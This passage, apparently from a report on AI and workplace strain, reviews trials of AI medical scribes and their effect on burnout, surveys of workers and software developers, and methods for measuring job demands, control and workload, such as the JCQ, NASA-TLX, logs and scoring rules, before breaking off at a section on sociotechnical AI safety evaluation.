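| Mini-Z, a questionnaire on burnout, stress and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) |

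Doctors with DAX Copilot felt less exhausted even though they did not clearly save any time. Writing a note may be less tiring when a draft already exists, even if it takes just as long. But the doctors knew whether they had the tool, so enthusiasm in one group or disappointment in the other could have affected their answers. The trial's main outcome was time, and the team wants larger trials to confirm the burnout results.

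Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the figures reflect the effect of having access to a scribe. Using one at every visit might have a larger effect.

The second trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), made burnout a main outcome. The University of Wisconsin's health system gave 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants an AI scribe made by Abridge. Three groups started at different, randomly assigned times over 24 weeks, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Abridge did not fund the trial.

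A combined score for exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. This is a substantial change from the starting average of about 2.5. Afshar and Baumann found no sign that the change grew or faded during the trial.

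Professional fulfilment rose by only 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28). That interval just excludes zero, but the result did not pass the stricter test that applied because the team had split the usual 5 percent allowance for false positives between two main outcomes.

Clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day (0.36 hours) on notes. Work outside normal hours appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but without the most extreme 3 percent of observations the estimate dropped to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. All the participants had said they were willing to use the tool, so the results may not apply to reluctant clinicians.

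### Before-and-after studies of burnout

In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (JAMA Network Open), Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 263 clinicians in six American health systems before and after 30 days with Abridge's scribe. The study had no comparison group. It measured burnout with a single question and counted anyone who was at least "beginning to burn out". Among the 186 clinicians in the burnout analysis, the share with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent, a drop of 13.1 percentage points (6.5 to 19.7), and the share with severe burnout fell from 18.4 to 12.2 percent.

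The share of clinicians with burnout fell by about a quarter, though the paper also describes the odds of burnout as 74 percent lower. That figure is a statistical model's estimate of the change in odds for an individual clinician. For the group as a whole, the odds (the number with burnout divided by the number without) fell by about 41 percent.

Some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with the scribe. People may volunteer for such a tool when work is at its worst, then feel better a month later with or without it. Of the 451 participants, only 272 completed both surveys, and those who disliked the scribe may have been less likely to answer the second one. Answers were not anonymous, Abridge sent the surveys for five of the six health systems, and the follow-up questions began with "With Abridge". Some authors worked for the company, although the two who did the analysis received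 no payment from it.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians for three months in a Hawaii pilot of the same product. Burnout fell from 59.5 to 50.6 percent, but the change was not statistically significant. A fall of about 9 points is within the larger study's confidence interval, so the two results are compatible. The pilot also used a test that treats the before and after answers as if they came from different people, which makes a change harder to detect.

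The Hawaii pilot shows that an AI scribe can ease a task much more than it eases burnout. Clinicians rated writing notes as 46 percent less mentally demanding than before, but their average burnout score fell only from 2.8 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Notes are one part of the job, and the scribe doesn't help with difficult patients or staff shortages.

*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI scribes on 160 clinicians at an American academic hospital. Burnout scores fell with both. The trial randomized the order in which clinicians tried the scribes but had no group without AI, so it is better evidence about which product to buy than about whether scribes reduce burnout.

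In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) combined three before-and-after studies of scribes, including the one by Olson and colleagues. The odds of burnout were about half as high with a scribe (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). They calculated that the true odds ratio at a new hospital would probably fall between 0.06 and 3.82, which covers anything from a near-disappearance of burnout to a large increase. A range based on only three studies is bound to be wide. They rated the certainty of the evidence on burnout as low.

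### Why note-taking is a favourable case

An AI scribe takes away a task that many doctors dislike. According to Olson and colleagues, doctors spend more than half their working day on electronic records and only a quarter face to face with patients. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review of the research, identifies documentation and messages as the burden most strongly implicated in burnout.

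Clinicians also keep control of the work. They choose which visits to record, and they can change or discard the draft. The scribe does not determine the diagnosis, the treatment or the length of the visit.

Checking the draft is relatively easy because the clinician can compare it with a conversation they just had. Clinicians in Hawaii reported that 84 percent of the notes they rated needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. Clinicians still have to read the drafts carefully, since doctors in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally".

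In two studies, medical AI that gave staff something more to check did not bring the relief that scribes do. Gong, Bang and Lee describe a children's emergency department where software that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, raised staff's workload scores from 43 to 57. In a German hospital, radiologists took 23.1 minutes to read a prostate scan with AI and 15.7 minutes without it, and did not find the work any easier with AI. Neither study measured whether staff became more burned out.

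An employer could also fill the time that a scribe saves with more patients. After 30 days, clinicians in Olson's study were slightly more likely to agree that they could fit in another patient if urgently needed. The 22 minutes a day that clinicians in Wisconsin saved is enough for a short appointment. If a clinic added one to each day's schedule, its clinicians would write notes more easily but see more patients, and the trials do not show how exhausted they would be.

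### Surveys of the wider workforce

The best national survey on AI and wellbeing at work found no clear link between AI use and job satisfaction. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) analysed answers from 5,742 employees whom Statistics Finland surveyed in 2023. Of these, 9 percent were personally involved with AI at work, 19 percent said their workplace used AI but they did not, and 71 percent said their workplace did not use it.

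In the survey, AI users rated their job satisfaction 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale than people in workplaces without AI. Adjusting for occupation, education, health and other characteristics reduced the difference to 0.05 points, with a margin of error of about 0.09. Most of the original difference therefore came from the kinds of people and jobs that use AI. These results make a large average effect on satisfaction unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

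Users did report more work engagement (enthusiasm, energy and enjoyment of being absorbed in the work), by 12 percent of a standard deviation after the same adjustments. The difference was 36 percent of a standard deviation among those who said it was "totally true" that AI was essential to their work, but only 99 people gave that answer. Enthusiastic workers may also be quicker to take up AI.

People can be both absorbed in their work and exhausted by it, so high engagement does not rule out strain. Bryson and colleagues did not measure burnout. They also adjusted for self-rated health, which would hide any effect of AI that came through changes in health. They suggest that Finland's strong unions and social safety net may weaken both the benefits and the harms of AI, but they could not test this because they studied only one country.

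*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* analysed a survey of more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries and found slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security among people with more exposure to AI. But its measure of exposure combined AI systems with algorithmic allocation of work and automated tracking, so algorithmic management could account for the entire result. The study also did not find support for its hypothesis that AI harms wellbeing by making workers feel threatened.

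These surveys and the two NEJM AI trials provide little evidence about AI agents. The Finnish survey took place before agents were in wide use, and it covered AI in general, from chatbots to machine translation. The trials tested software that drafts one document at a time. People report fatigue from overseeing agents, which could become a bigger source of strain as more people do this work. But the vendors' surveys on this fatigue deserve less weight than the trials or the Finnish data.

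### Burnout among software developers

Developers with heavier workloads and less autonomy report more burnout, but the main study of this does not show that AI is the reason. Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2026), in *From Gains to Strains*, surveyed 442 people, mostly software developers, whom they recruited largely through open-source projects. They used the job demands-resources model. Demands consisted of workload and pressure from the organisation to use AI, while resources consisted of autonomy and access to time and training for learning AI. Their estimates amount to this equation, in which every quantity is in standard deviations:

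burnout = 0.40 × demands − 0.36 × resources − 0.25 × favourable view of AI

If two developers have the same resources and the same view of AI, but one has demands one standard deviation higher, the equation predicts that this developer's burnout score will be 0.40 standard deviations higher. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.31 to 0.48 for demands and −0.45 to −0.28 for resources, so both associations are well established in this sample. Demands, resources and view of AI together account for about 40 percent of the variation in burnout.

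Researchers call such numbers path coefficients, because diagrams of these models show an arrow running from each predictor to the outcome. The arrows represent assumed effects. The survey asked everyone once, so the same numbers would appear if exhausted people experienced an ordinary workload as heavy, or if something else caused both the workload and the burnout. A team that has lost half its staff, for example, will have more work per person, less freedom to choose tasks and more burnout, whether or not anyone uses AI. Feng and colleagues describe their results as associations.

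The burnout and workload questions also overlap. The burnout score includes items on whether the workload is manageable and whether the job is secure, and one workload item is "I often have to do more work than I can do well". Part of the 0.40 therefore comes from measuring workload twice.

A more basic problem is that the equation does not include how much anyone uses AI. Feng and colleagues conclude that adopting generative AI "heightens burnout by increasing job demands", but they did not test whether developers who use it more face higher job demands. Workload contributed more to the result than pressure to use AI, and the workload items they quote do not mention AI. A survey of developers who had never used AI might have produced a similar coefficient, since Karasek found the same pattern among workers in the 1970s.

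The equation only adds the effects of demands and resources, so it also cannot test Feng and colleagues' suggestion that resources buffer people against high demands.

The developers' written comments are more informative about AI. Some blamed their managers more than the software, including one who wrote that "the tools are fine, what they've done to leadership expectations is absolutely awful". Another had more work than before because they were expected to do more with AI. Developers who could use AI as they pleased described it as unobtrusive. These comments show how AI could cause strain, but not how often it does.

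### Frequent use with and without a clear strategy

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), a much larger American study, does measure AI use. This working paper from the research network CESifo uses Gallup surveys from 2023 to early 2026, in which more than 30,000 employees reported how often they used AI, how often they felt burned out and whether their employer had a clear AI strategy. Makridis works for Gallup, which advises employers on managing their staff.

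Frequent users, who used AI at least a few times a week, reported more burnout when they saw no clear strategy. The difference almost disappeared when they did see one:

| Difference in burnout linked to frequent AI use | No clear strategy | Clear strategy |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +0.115 standard deviations | +0.041 |
| People who changed employer | +0.272 | +0.038 |

Each figure in the second column is the sum of two published estimates, such as 0.115 − 0.074 = 0.041 for all workers. On these figures, a clear strategy shrinks the link between AI use and burnout but doesn't reverse it, although Makridis writes that it tends to. The link is small in any case. A difference of 0.115 standard deviations would move a worker from the middle of the burnout ranking to about the 55th percentile.

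A clear AI strategy may be a sign of good management in general. Employees were more likely to say their employer had one if they trusted its leaders and received useful feedback. Makridis suggests that they infer the strategy from how managers behave day to day. An employer that published an AI strategy without changing anything else might see no benefit.

The larger figures for people who change employer are hard to interpret, because these people get a new manager, new colleagues and often a new workload along with any new AI strategy. The engagement results are another reason for caution, because most of the apparent benefit of a clear strategy came from differences between people. A clear strategy appeared to improve the link between frequent use and engagement by 0.213 standard deviations, but by only 0.064 when Makridis compared each person with themselves over time.

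### Do the findings fit the demand-control model?

The note-taking trials fit the demand-control model well. AI scribes lowered job demands and left clinicians in control of their work, and exhaustion fell. The developer survey also fits, since burnout was higher among people with high demands and little autonomy, but this is evidence about their jobs more than about AI.

The Finnish result is compatible with the model but does not support it. An average effect close to zero could mean that AI makes some jobs easier and others more pressured, or that it has no effect on anyone. To tell which, researchers would need to know whose demands and control had changed.

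Makridis's result is ambiguous in another way, because a clear strategy is not the same as control. A clear strategy could reduce demands by sparing people conflicting instructions, or it could be a form of support from supervisors. It could also be an order to use AI every day, which would make expectations clear but reduce workers' control.

The model is mainly about lasting strain, and 30 days is a short time to observe it. Answers given after a month may reflect relief at losing a tedious chore. None of these scribe studies or worker surveys shows whether AI changes the risk of clinical depression or heart disease.

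### Who gains and who loses

The best-documented reductions in strain and burnout are among clinicians. In the study by Olson and colleagues, burnout scores fell about equally for men and women. They fell most in family medicine and paediatrics, by about one point on a ten-point scale compared with half a point overall, but the team treated these comparisons as exploratory.

Among developers, those in coding roles and at larger organisations felt more pressure to use AI. Those at larger organisations also had less autonomy but more access to training, while experienced developers had more autonomy and more training. Under the model, inexperienced developers at large companies should therefore be under more strain than their senior colleagues. But Feng and colleagues found no reliable difference in burnout by role, experience or size of organisation, perhaps because their sample was too small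 or because other parts of the job matter more. In the separate survey on "brain fry", though, marketing staff and developers reported it more often than managers did.

As with control, comparing users with non-users makes AI look better than it should, because senior and well-paid people use it most. By early 2026, more than 40 percent of senior leaders in Gallup's surveys used it frequently, compared with just over 20 percent of non-managers. Frequent use was also more than twice as common in households earning over $180,000 a year as in those earning under $48,000.

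Fear of being replaced may matter more for wellbeing than using AI does. In Finland, 15.5 percent of AI users saw a threat of technology replacing their work, compared with 5.4 percent of people in workplaces without AI. Those who saw this threat were less satisfied with their jobs whether or not they used AI, and wellbeing was highest among AI users who did not. Bryson and colleagues also cite Chinese research in which worries about job loss and outdated skills reduced the benefits of AI, especially for less-skilled workers. Across Finland, however, the share who felt threatened was about 8 percent in both 2018 and 2023.

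A tool can reduce strain for its users and take work away from other people. Before the AI scribe was introduced, 250 clinicians in the University of Wisconsin's health system used virtual scribes, who typically listen in remotely and write the notes. After the wider rollout, only 35 still did, and the health system's costs for these scribes fell by $4.4 million. The trial measured how the clinicians felt, but not how the scribes felt.

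## How can these changes be measured?

Occupational health researchers have standard questionnaires for job demands, control, support and burnout, and an employer can use most of them to study AI's effects. Their main weakness is that some questions become ambiguous once an AI agent does part of the work. Workers are also fairly reliable about how much control they have, less reliable about the demands of their job, and often wrong about how much time AI saves them.

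### Questionnaires about the job

Karasek's own instrument is the Job Content Questionnaire (JCQ). The original has 49 questions, and according to *Factor Structure and Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Demand Control Support Model*, Scandinavian researchers mostly use a 17-question version that Töres Theorell proposed in 1988. In the original, people rate statements about their job from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). If agreement means less of the quantity, as with "I have enough time", researchers reverse the answer, so that 1 counts as 4. The usual scores are:

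skill discretion = 2 × (sum of six answers)

decision authority = 4 × (sum of three answers)

control = skill discretion + decision authority

demands = 3 × (working fast + working hard) + 2 × (excessive work + too little time + conflicting requests)

The multipliers give authority as much weight as skill, although authority has half as many questions. Demands scores range from 12 to 48 and control scores from 24 to 96. These formulas are easy to get wrong. *Intensive Care Unit Nurses in Iran* prints a version that doubles the whole demands score instead of only the last three answers. That gives a range of 18 to 72, but the same table lists 12 to 48.

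The JCQ suits studies of AI because it scores authority and skill separately before adding them up. But it doesn't ask whether workers can refuse to use a tool or overrule it. Its five demand questions also leave out interruptions, which matter to people whose AI agents stop unpredictably. The French version in *Health-promoting work schedules among nurses and nurse assistants in France* has three questions on fragmented and unpredictable work, so it would be a better choice for studying people who supervise agents.

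A second version, JCQ 2.0, covers more of the organisation around the job. Its task-level and organisation-level parts have 54 questions in 18 scales, six of which come from the original, according to *The Cross-Sectional Association of Scales from the Job Content Questionnaire 2*. *An International Comparative Reliability and Concurrent Validity Assessment* lists the new scales, including ones for workers' influence on the organisation's decisions, the fairness of its procedures and workers' worry about their careers. An employer could use them to find out whether staff had any say in how AI was introduced. The pilot studies covered about 16,000 workers in Korea, China, Australia and Germany, though nearly all the Koreans were men.

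The Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire, which does not follow a single theory, covers demands, influence and support, as well as emotional demands, predictability, recognition, job insecurity and burnout. One question is whether people can influence the amount of work they get. Their answers would show a loss of control when managers raise targets. Another is whether they worry that new technology will make them redundant. This is useful because in Finland, people with this fear were less satisfied with their jobs, whether or not they used AI. With so many scales, however, some scores are likely to change by chance.

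The British Health and Safety Executive's indicator tool, written for employers, has 35 questions on demands, control, support from managers, support from colleagues, relationships, role and change. The questions on control include whether people can decide when to take a break and whether they have a say in their work speed. Those on change include whether managers consult staff about changes at work. The tool has no scale for skill, so an employer who used only this tool would not notice if AI had made jobs less skilled.

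The Work Design Questionnaire, by Frederick Morgeson and Stephen Humphrey, has the most detailed questions on autonomy. Its 77 questions cover 21 features of a job, with separate scales for control over scheduling, decisions and methods. Someone who supervises an AI agent may gain control over scheduling but lose control over methods, which a single autonomy score would not show. The questionnaire has no scale for time pressure or the amount of work, so an employer would need to add questions on both from another source.

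Strain can be measured with the Copenhagen Burnout Inventory, which has 19 questions on how often or how much people feel worn out in general, because of their work, and because of their clients. Unlike the question about "brain fry", the general questions do not name a cause, so people can answer them without deciding whether AI is to blame. This also means that a change in the score does not show that AI caused it. The client questions need careful interpretation if a chatbot takes the easy cases, because clients may seem more exhausting when only the difficult cases still reach a person.

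### Questions that change their meaning

These questionnaires are meant for people who do the work themselves. If an agent does part of it, two people in the same job can reasonably give opposite answers. The questions in the table come from versions of the JCQ, and the wording on time and repetition is from the 17-question version in *Exploring the link between work-related psychosocial factors and professional quality of life*.

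| Question | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does your job require working very fast? | I have to hurry | The agent is fast, and I wait for it |
| Do you have enough time to do everything? | I finish my own tasks | I have time to check everything the agent did |
| Do you have to do the same thing over and over again? | No, the agent does the repetitive part | Yes, I approve its output all day |
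| Can you choose how to do your work? | I choose what to tell the agent | The agent chooses the method |
| Do colleagues help you get the job done? | People help me | I have what I need because AI helps me |

The problem is worst when a company surveys people before and after it introduces agents. A score can then change because the job has changed, because people understand the question differently, or both. A short instruction could reduce the confusion. It could tell people, for example, to count time spent checking AI output as work and to exclude AI when they answer questions about colleagues. Both surveys would need to include the same instruction.

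Employers should keep the original questions, so that they can compare the scores with other studies, and add new questions about AI at the end. Useful questions would cover whether people can do a task without AI when they think that is better, whether they have to justify rejecting its output, and how often they are held responsible for output they had no time to check. These questions lack the standard ones' long record of use, so it is better to report the answers to each separately than to combine them into a score. Interviewing a few staff beforehand would show whether they understand the new questions as intended.

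### NASA-TLX

The questionnaires above cover a whole job. The most common tool for measuring the mental workload of a single task is the Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA developed in experiments that included simulated and real flights. People rate the task on six scales from 0 to 100 right after doing it.

| Rating | What people rate | Possible confusion with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | Does keeping track of other agents count? |
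| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | Little, but in office work a near-zero rating lowers the average |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt from the pace | The agent's pace or the deadline? |
| Performance | How successful and satisfied they were, from good (0) to poor (100) | Their own checking or the agent's result? |
| Effort | How hard they worked to reach that level of performance | The agent may have reached it with little help |
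| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | Frustration with the task or with the agent? |

The raw score is the plain average:

raw score = sum of the six ratings ÷ 6

For the weighted score, people also see all 15 possible pairs of the six scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they picked it, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15:

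weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

Suppose a programmer reviews an agent's code and gives ratings of 80 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 70 for temporal demand, 40 for performance, 60 for effort and 45 for frustration. The raw score is the average rating, 300 ÷ 6 = 50. If the weights, in the same order, are 5, 0, 4, 1, 3 and 2, the weighted score is (400 + 0 + 280 + 40 + 180 + 90) ÷ 15 = 66. The weighted score is higher because it leaves out the irrelevant physical rating and gives the two highest ratings the most weight.

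In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) had people rate the workload of a chart-reading task. Among the seven who used the full procedure, the same ratings gave an average score of 65 when weighted and 52 when raw. People found the full procedure more frustrating than the short one, and it took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81.

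Neither the raw nor the weighted score is clearly better. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared them. The raw score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less sensitive and sometimes equally sensitive. It is more practical for someone who rates several tasks a day, as long as it isn't compared with weighted scores from other studies. Hart, one of the scale's developers, also warned that people who add, drop or redefine ratings have to test the new version before using it, and that still calling it NASA-TLX makes results hard to compare.

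Three other limits of the scale matter for studies of AI. There is no agreed score above which workload is too high, so researchers can use the scale to tell whether one way of working is harder than another, but not whether either is harmful. Ratings also depend on what people did just before, so a task may seem easy after an hour of repairing an agent's mistakes. The performance scale runs from good to poor, which NASA's instructions note has confused some people. If a few of them mark "good" at the wrong end, a successful task will get too high a workload score.

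The ratings still seem to reflect performance when people work with AI. In the coding experiment in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), people who rated their own performance highly did better, and those who reported high effort did worse, both with AI and without it. Only the rating of physical demand was related to performance differently with AI than without it.

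An AI agent can work for hours with only a few minutes of a person's attention, so it is often unclear what counts as "the task". An employer could have people rate each check of the agent's work instead of the whole run. In NASA's flight simulations, people watched a recording of what they had done and gave ratings that closely matched those they had given at the time. Office workers could do the same with screen recordings, though many would dislike having their screens recorded.

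### How far can self-reports be trusted?

Workers' answers about control agree well with trained observers' assessments, but their answers about demands agree much less. The ILO Encyclopaedia, citing a 1988 review, gives typical correlations of 0.70 or higher for control and about 0.35 for demands. This means the two measures share about half their variation for control and an eighth for demands. An employer can therefore be fairly confident in a survey that shows a loss of control, but should look for other evidence before concluding that demands have changed.

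Workers may still be right about demands despite the lower figure, because observers can see whether a machine sets someone's pace but not how hard it is to decide whether a contract clause is safe. The ILO Encyclopaedia notes that expert observation works best for repetitive jobs and worst for the varied work of managers and professionals, who are among the heaviest users of AI. Someone closely checking an agent's output may look the same as someone waiting for the agent to finish.

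Averaging the answers of people who do similar work removes some individual bias. If one person in a team of ten always rates the job harshly, the team's average moves only a little. Averaging also reduces random error, which is considerable because the scales are short. *Associations between Job Strain and Arterial Stiffness*, a Thai study, reported how consistently people answered each set of questions, using a coefficient for which 1 is perfect. It was 0.65 for demand and 0.73 for control, so a change of a few points in one person's score means little. But if only one member of a team uses AI, the team's average mostly hides the effect on that person.

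Researchers have also looked for physical signs of strain, which would not depend on self-reports. *Chronic Occupational Stress and Immune–Inflammatory Dysregulation* (Boicea Camen, Boldeanu and colleagues, 2026) reviews measures such as cortisol in saliva or hair and markers of inflammation in the blood. None is specific enough to work stress, and none has been shown to predict health better than questionnaires and ordinary medical assessment do. The review does not support using them for routine monitoring, so an employer has no good reason to collect them.

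### What developers believed about their speed

People are especially poor at judging how much time AI saves them. In the best-known demonstration, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

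The trial's speed result is now out of date. It tested tools from February to June 2025, on projects that the developers already knew very well. Its lesson about measurement has lasted better. The developers recorded their own time on each task as they worked, and also recorded their screens for much of the work. The 20 percent figure was a general impression they gave at the end. The two self-reports pointed in opposite directions, and the times recorded during the work were more useful.

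METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools from August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks now took the returning developers an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part.

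The missing people and tasks were probably those AI helps most, so the true time saving is likely larger than the estimates. METR thinks developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much faster. Employers will have the same problem if they ask staff to give up a tool they like, and this affects the choice of comparison group.

Experiments with easier tasks suggest why people overestimate the time AI saves. In one study from *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked some people to predict how long simple tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists, would take. They randomly assigned others to do the tasks with or without a chatbot. People expected AI to save 56 seconds per task, but it saved less than 8, a saving small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower,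 because writing or pasting a prompt took longer than answering unaided.

AI reduced effort by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, but people had predicted a reduction of 0.90. They predicted the effort of working with AI almost exactly but overestimated the effort of working without it. Although these were predictions rather than memories, anyone who has stopped doing a task by hand has to make a similar guess about how much effort it would take. This casts some doubt on questions that ask people to compare their effort with what it would have been without AI, such as those in Lee and colleagues' survey of knowledge workers. It is safer to have people rate the effort of a task they have just done, and to compare the ratings for tasks done with and without AI.

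The wording of a survey question matters even if people answer accurately. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast. When asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, they gave medians of only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who builds a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours has worked much faster, but has saved no time if they would never have built it without AI. "How much time did AI save you?" is a poor question about workload because the answer can include hours the person would never have worked without AI.

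### Time records and logs

Time records made during the work depend less on memory than surveys do, but AI agents make them harder to keep. Some of METR's developers worked on something else while an agent was running and did not know how much time to report. An employer should separate the time a task takes from the time a person spends on it. Suppose someone runs three agents for an hour and spends 15 minutes instructing and checking each one. The agents' running times add up to three hours, but the person spent only 45 minutes on them. The first figure is useful for planning deliveries and the second for measuring workload, though neither includes the effort of switching between the agents.

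Software logs cover everyone, cost little and do not interrupt anyone. They can show how many tasks people finish, how late they work, how often they accept suggestions and how much of the checking falls to colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a 2025 report in which most developers felt more productive, while logs showed that their code took much longer to review. By May 2026, logs from 22,000 developers showed review time and bugs growing several times faster than individual gains. A survey of how productive people felt would have missed this. However, the review time in logs may include hours when the code was waiting to be read.

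Calculating time savings from logs is risky. METR (2026) used records of coding agents' work for seven of its staff to estimate how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long. METR's researcher called them a soft upper bound, because people use agents for the tasks that suit agents best and might not have done some of those tasks otherwise. Logs also don't measure authority, because they don't show whether a worker who accepted a suggestion felt free to refuse it.

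### Short surveys and tests without AI

Short surveys, repeated several times a week, can fill part of this gap. Researchers might ask people at random moments how pressed for time they are, whether they chose what they are doing, and whether they are using AI. People do not have to remember a whole month, and researchers can compare each person's answers on AI tasks with their answers on other tasks. The comparison is still imperfect, because people choose what to use AI for. In one of Yu and colleagues' studies, people who chose to use a chatbot reported slightly more effort than those who did not, whereas AI reduced effort when the researchers assigned it at random.

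Frequent questions also annoy people, and many in METR's survey complained of survey fatigue. Busy people are the most likely to skip the questions, which makes the workload look lighter than it is. Short surveys cannot replace a monthly one because working with AI can feel better at the time than in retrospect, as Ye found.

None of these methods can replace testing people's skills without AI. The test needs tasks of equal difficulty each time and a baseline, either from before the tool arrived or from similar people who have not used it. METR's experience suggests that the test should be short and take place in paid time. If people expect the result to affect their pay or position, they may practise for the test, which could hide a loss of skill.

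### The privacy cost of logging

Detailed logs can harm what an employer wants to measure. Workers who know that software records their activity have less control over how they appear to their manager, and may feel pressure to look busy. They may also stop asking an assistant about things they find difficult. Prompts can include workers' health problems, complaints about a supervisor or doubts about their own competence, so a log of prompts reveals more than a record of hours worked.

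Researchers can answer fewer questions with less intrusive logs. In the Copilot trial, records of how long people spent in each application were enough to show that they spent less time on email, but at the Chinese medical-device company, researchers needed the full text of employees' queries to find out how many were pointless.

An employer can intrude less on privacy by deciding what it wants to know before it collects anything. Counts and times are enough for most questions about workload. If the text of conversations is necessary, an outside researcher can classify a sample and then delete it. Managers should see results only for groups large enough to hide individuals, and the employer should promise not to use the data for appraisals. Survey answers are no longer anonymous once they are linked to logs. A third party can hold the key that connects them, but people who do not trust this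 arrangement will give answers they think are safe.

### From answers to a result

Researchers have to turn the answers into a measure of job strain, and the usual rules for doing this can give different results. Suppose demands and control are both scored from 0 to 100. After a company introduces an AI agent, a team's average demands rise from 60 to 68 and its average control rises from 70 to 72.

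| Scoring rule | Before | After | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four job types, cut-offs at 65 | Low-strain | Active | A different kind of job |
| Four job types, cut-offs at 75 | Passive | Passive | No change |
| High-strain or not, cut-offs at 65 | No | No | No change |
| Demands minus control | −10 | −4 | More job strain |
| Demands divided by control | 0.86 | 0.94 | More job strain |

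With cut-offs at 65, the company could say that AI had made the job active, with more chances to learn. A union could use the same answers to say that job strain had risen, because demands grew four times as much as control. Each claim would be correct under its own scoring rule. The difference between demands and control, which follows Karasek's "relative excess" form, and the ratio of the two don't show whether the job has become more active. The four job types don't show how far a job is from the cut-off, so a team that moves from 64 to 66 changes type, while one that moves from 66 to 90 does not.

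All five rules can also miss a loss of authority. If decision authority fell from 70 to 60 while skill discretion rose from 70 to 84, average control would still rise from 70 to 72, even though workers would be deciding less. Separate scores for demands, authority and skill are therefore more informative about AI's effects than any combination of them.

Researchers who do combine them must first put them on the same scale, because the JCQ's control score can be twice as high as its demands score:

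rescaled score = 100 × (score − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

A job in the middle of both scales has a demands score of 30 and a control score of 60. Without rescaling, demands minus control is −30 and demands divided by control is 0.5, which makes the job look very relaxed. After rescaling, both scores are 50, so the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1.

Published studies use all of these approaches. Madsen and colleagues counted people as having job strain if their demands were above the median for their study and their control was below the median. The Iranian study of nurses lists fixed cut-offs in the middle of each scale, and *The mediating effect of health behaviors*, a survey of police officers, divides demands by control. *Comparison of alternative versions of the job demand-control scales* describes how the questions also vary across 17 European studies.

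A systematic review found the same inconsistency among 496 studies published up to 2010. About half used the four job types, but with different cut-offs. Roughly a quarter kept demands and control separate, and about one in seven used their ratio. The number of JCQ questions ranged from 2 to 49. In 2026, Boicea Camen and colleagues concluded that definitions, questionnaires and thresholds still differ too much for a single worldwide figure on stress at work.

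With this much choice, an employer can probably find a rule that makes its AI system look harmless, and a critic can find one that makes it look damaging. The only way to prevent this is to set the exact questions, formula, cut-offs and main score before anyone sees the answers. The cut-offs must also stay the same in later surveys. If the employer uses each new survey's median as the cut-off, about half of its workers will always be classed as having "high" demands, even if AI has doubled everyone's workload.

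## What do developers, employers and regulators measure now?

AI developers mostly study conversations with their assistants, while employers mostly ask whether staff save time. Regulators tell employers to prevent harm from work, but usually let them choose how to measure the risk. Questionnaires exist for every part of the demand-control-support model, yet none of these groups routinely uses them to study AI.

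### Where the job fits in AI safety tests

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes testing AI in three layers. Suppose a company wants to evaluate software that drafts replies to customers. Capability evaluation tests the software by itself, for example by counting false statements in its drafts. Human interaction evaluation covers what happens when people use it, such as whether support workers notice the false statements. Systemic impact evaluation covers wider effects on institutions, the economy and society, such as whether employers stop hiring beginners.

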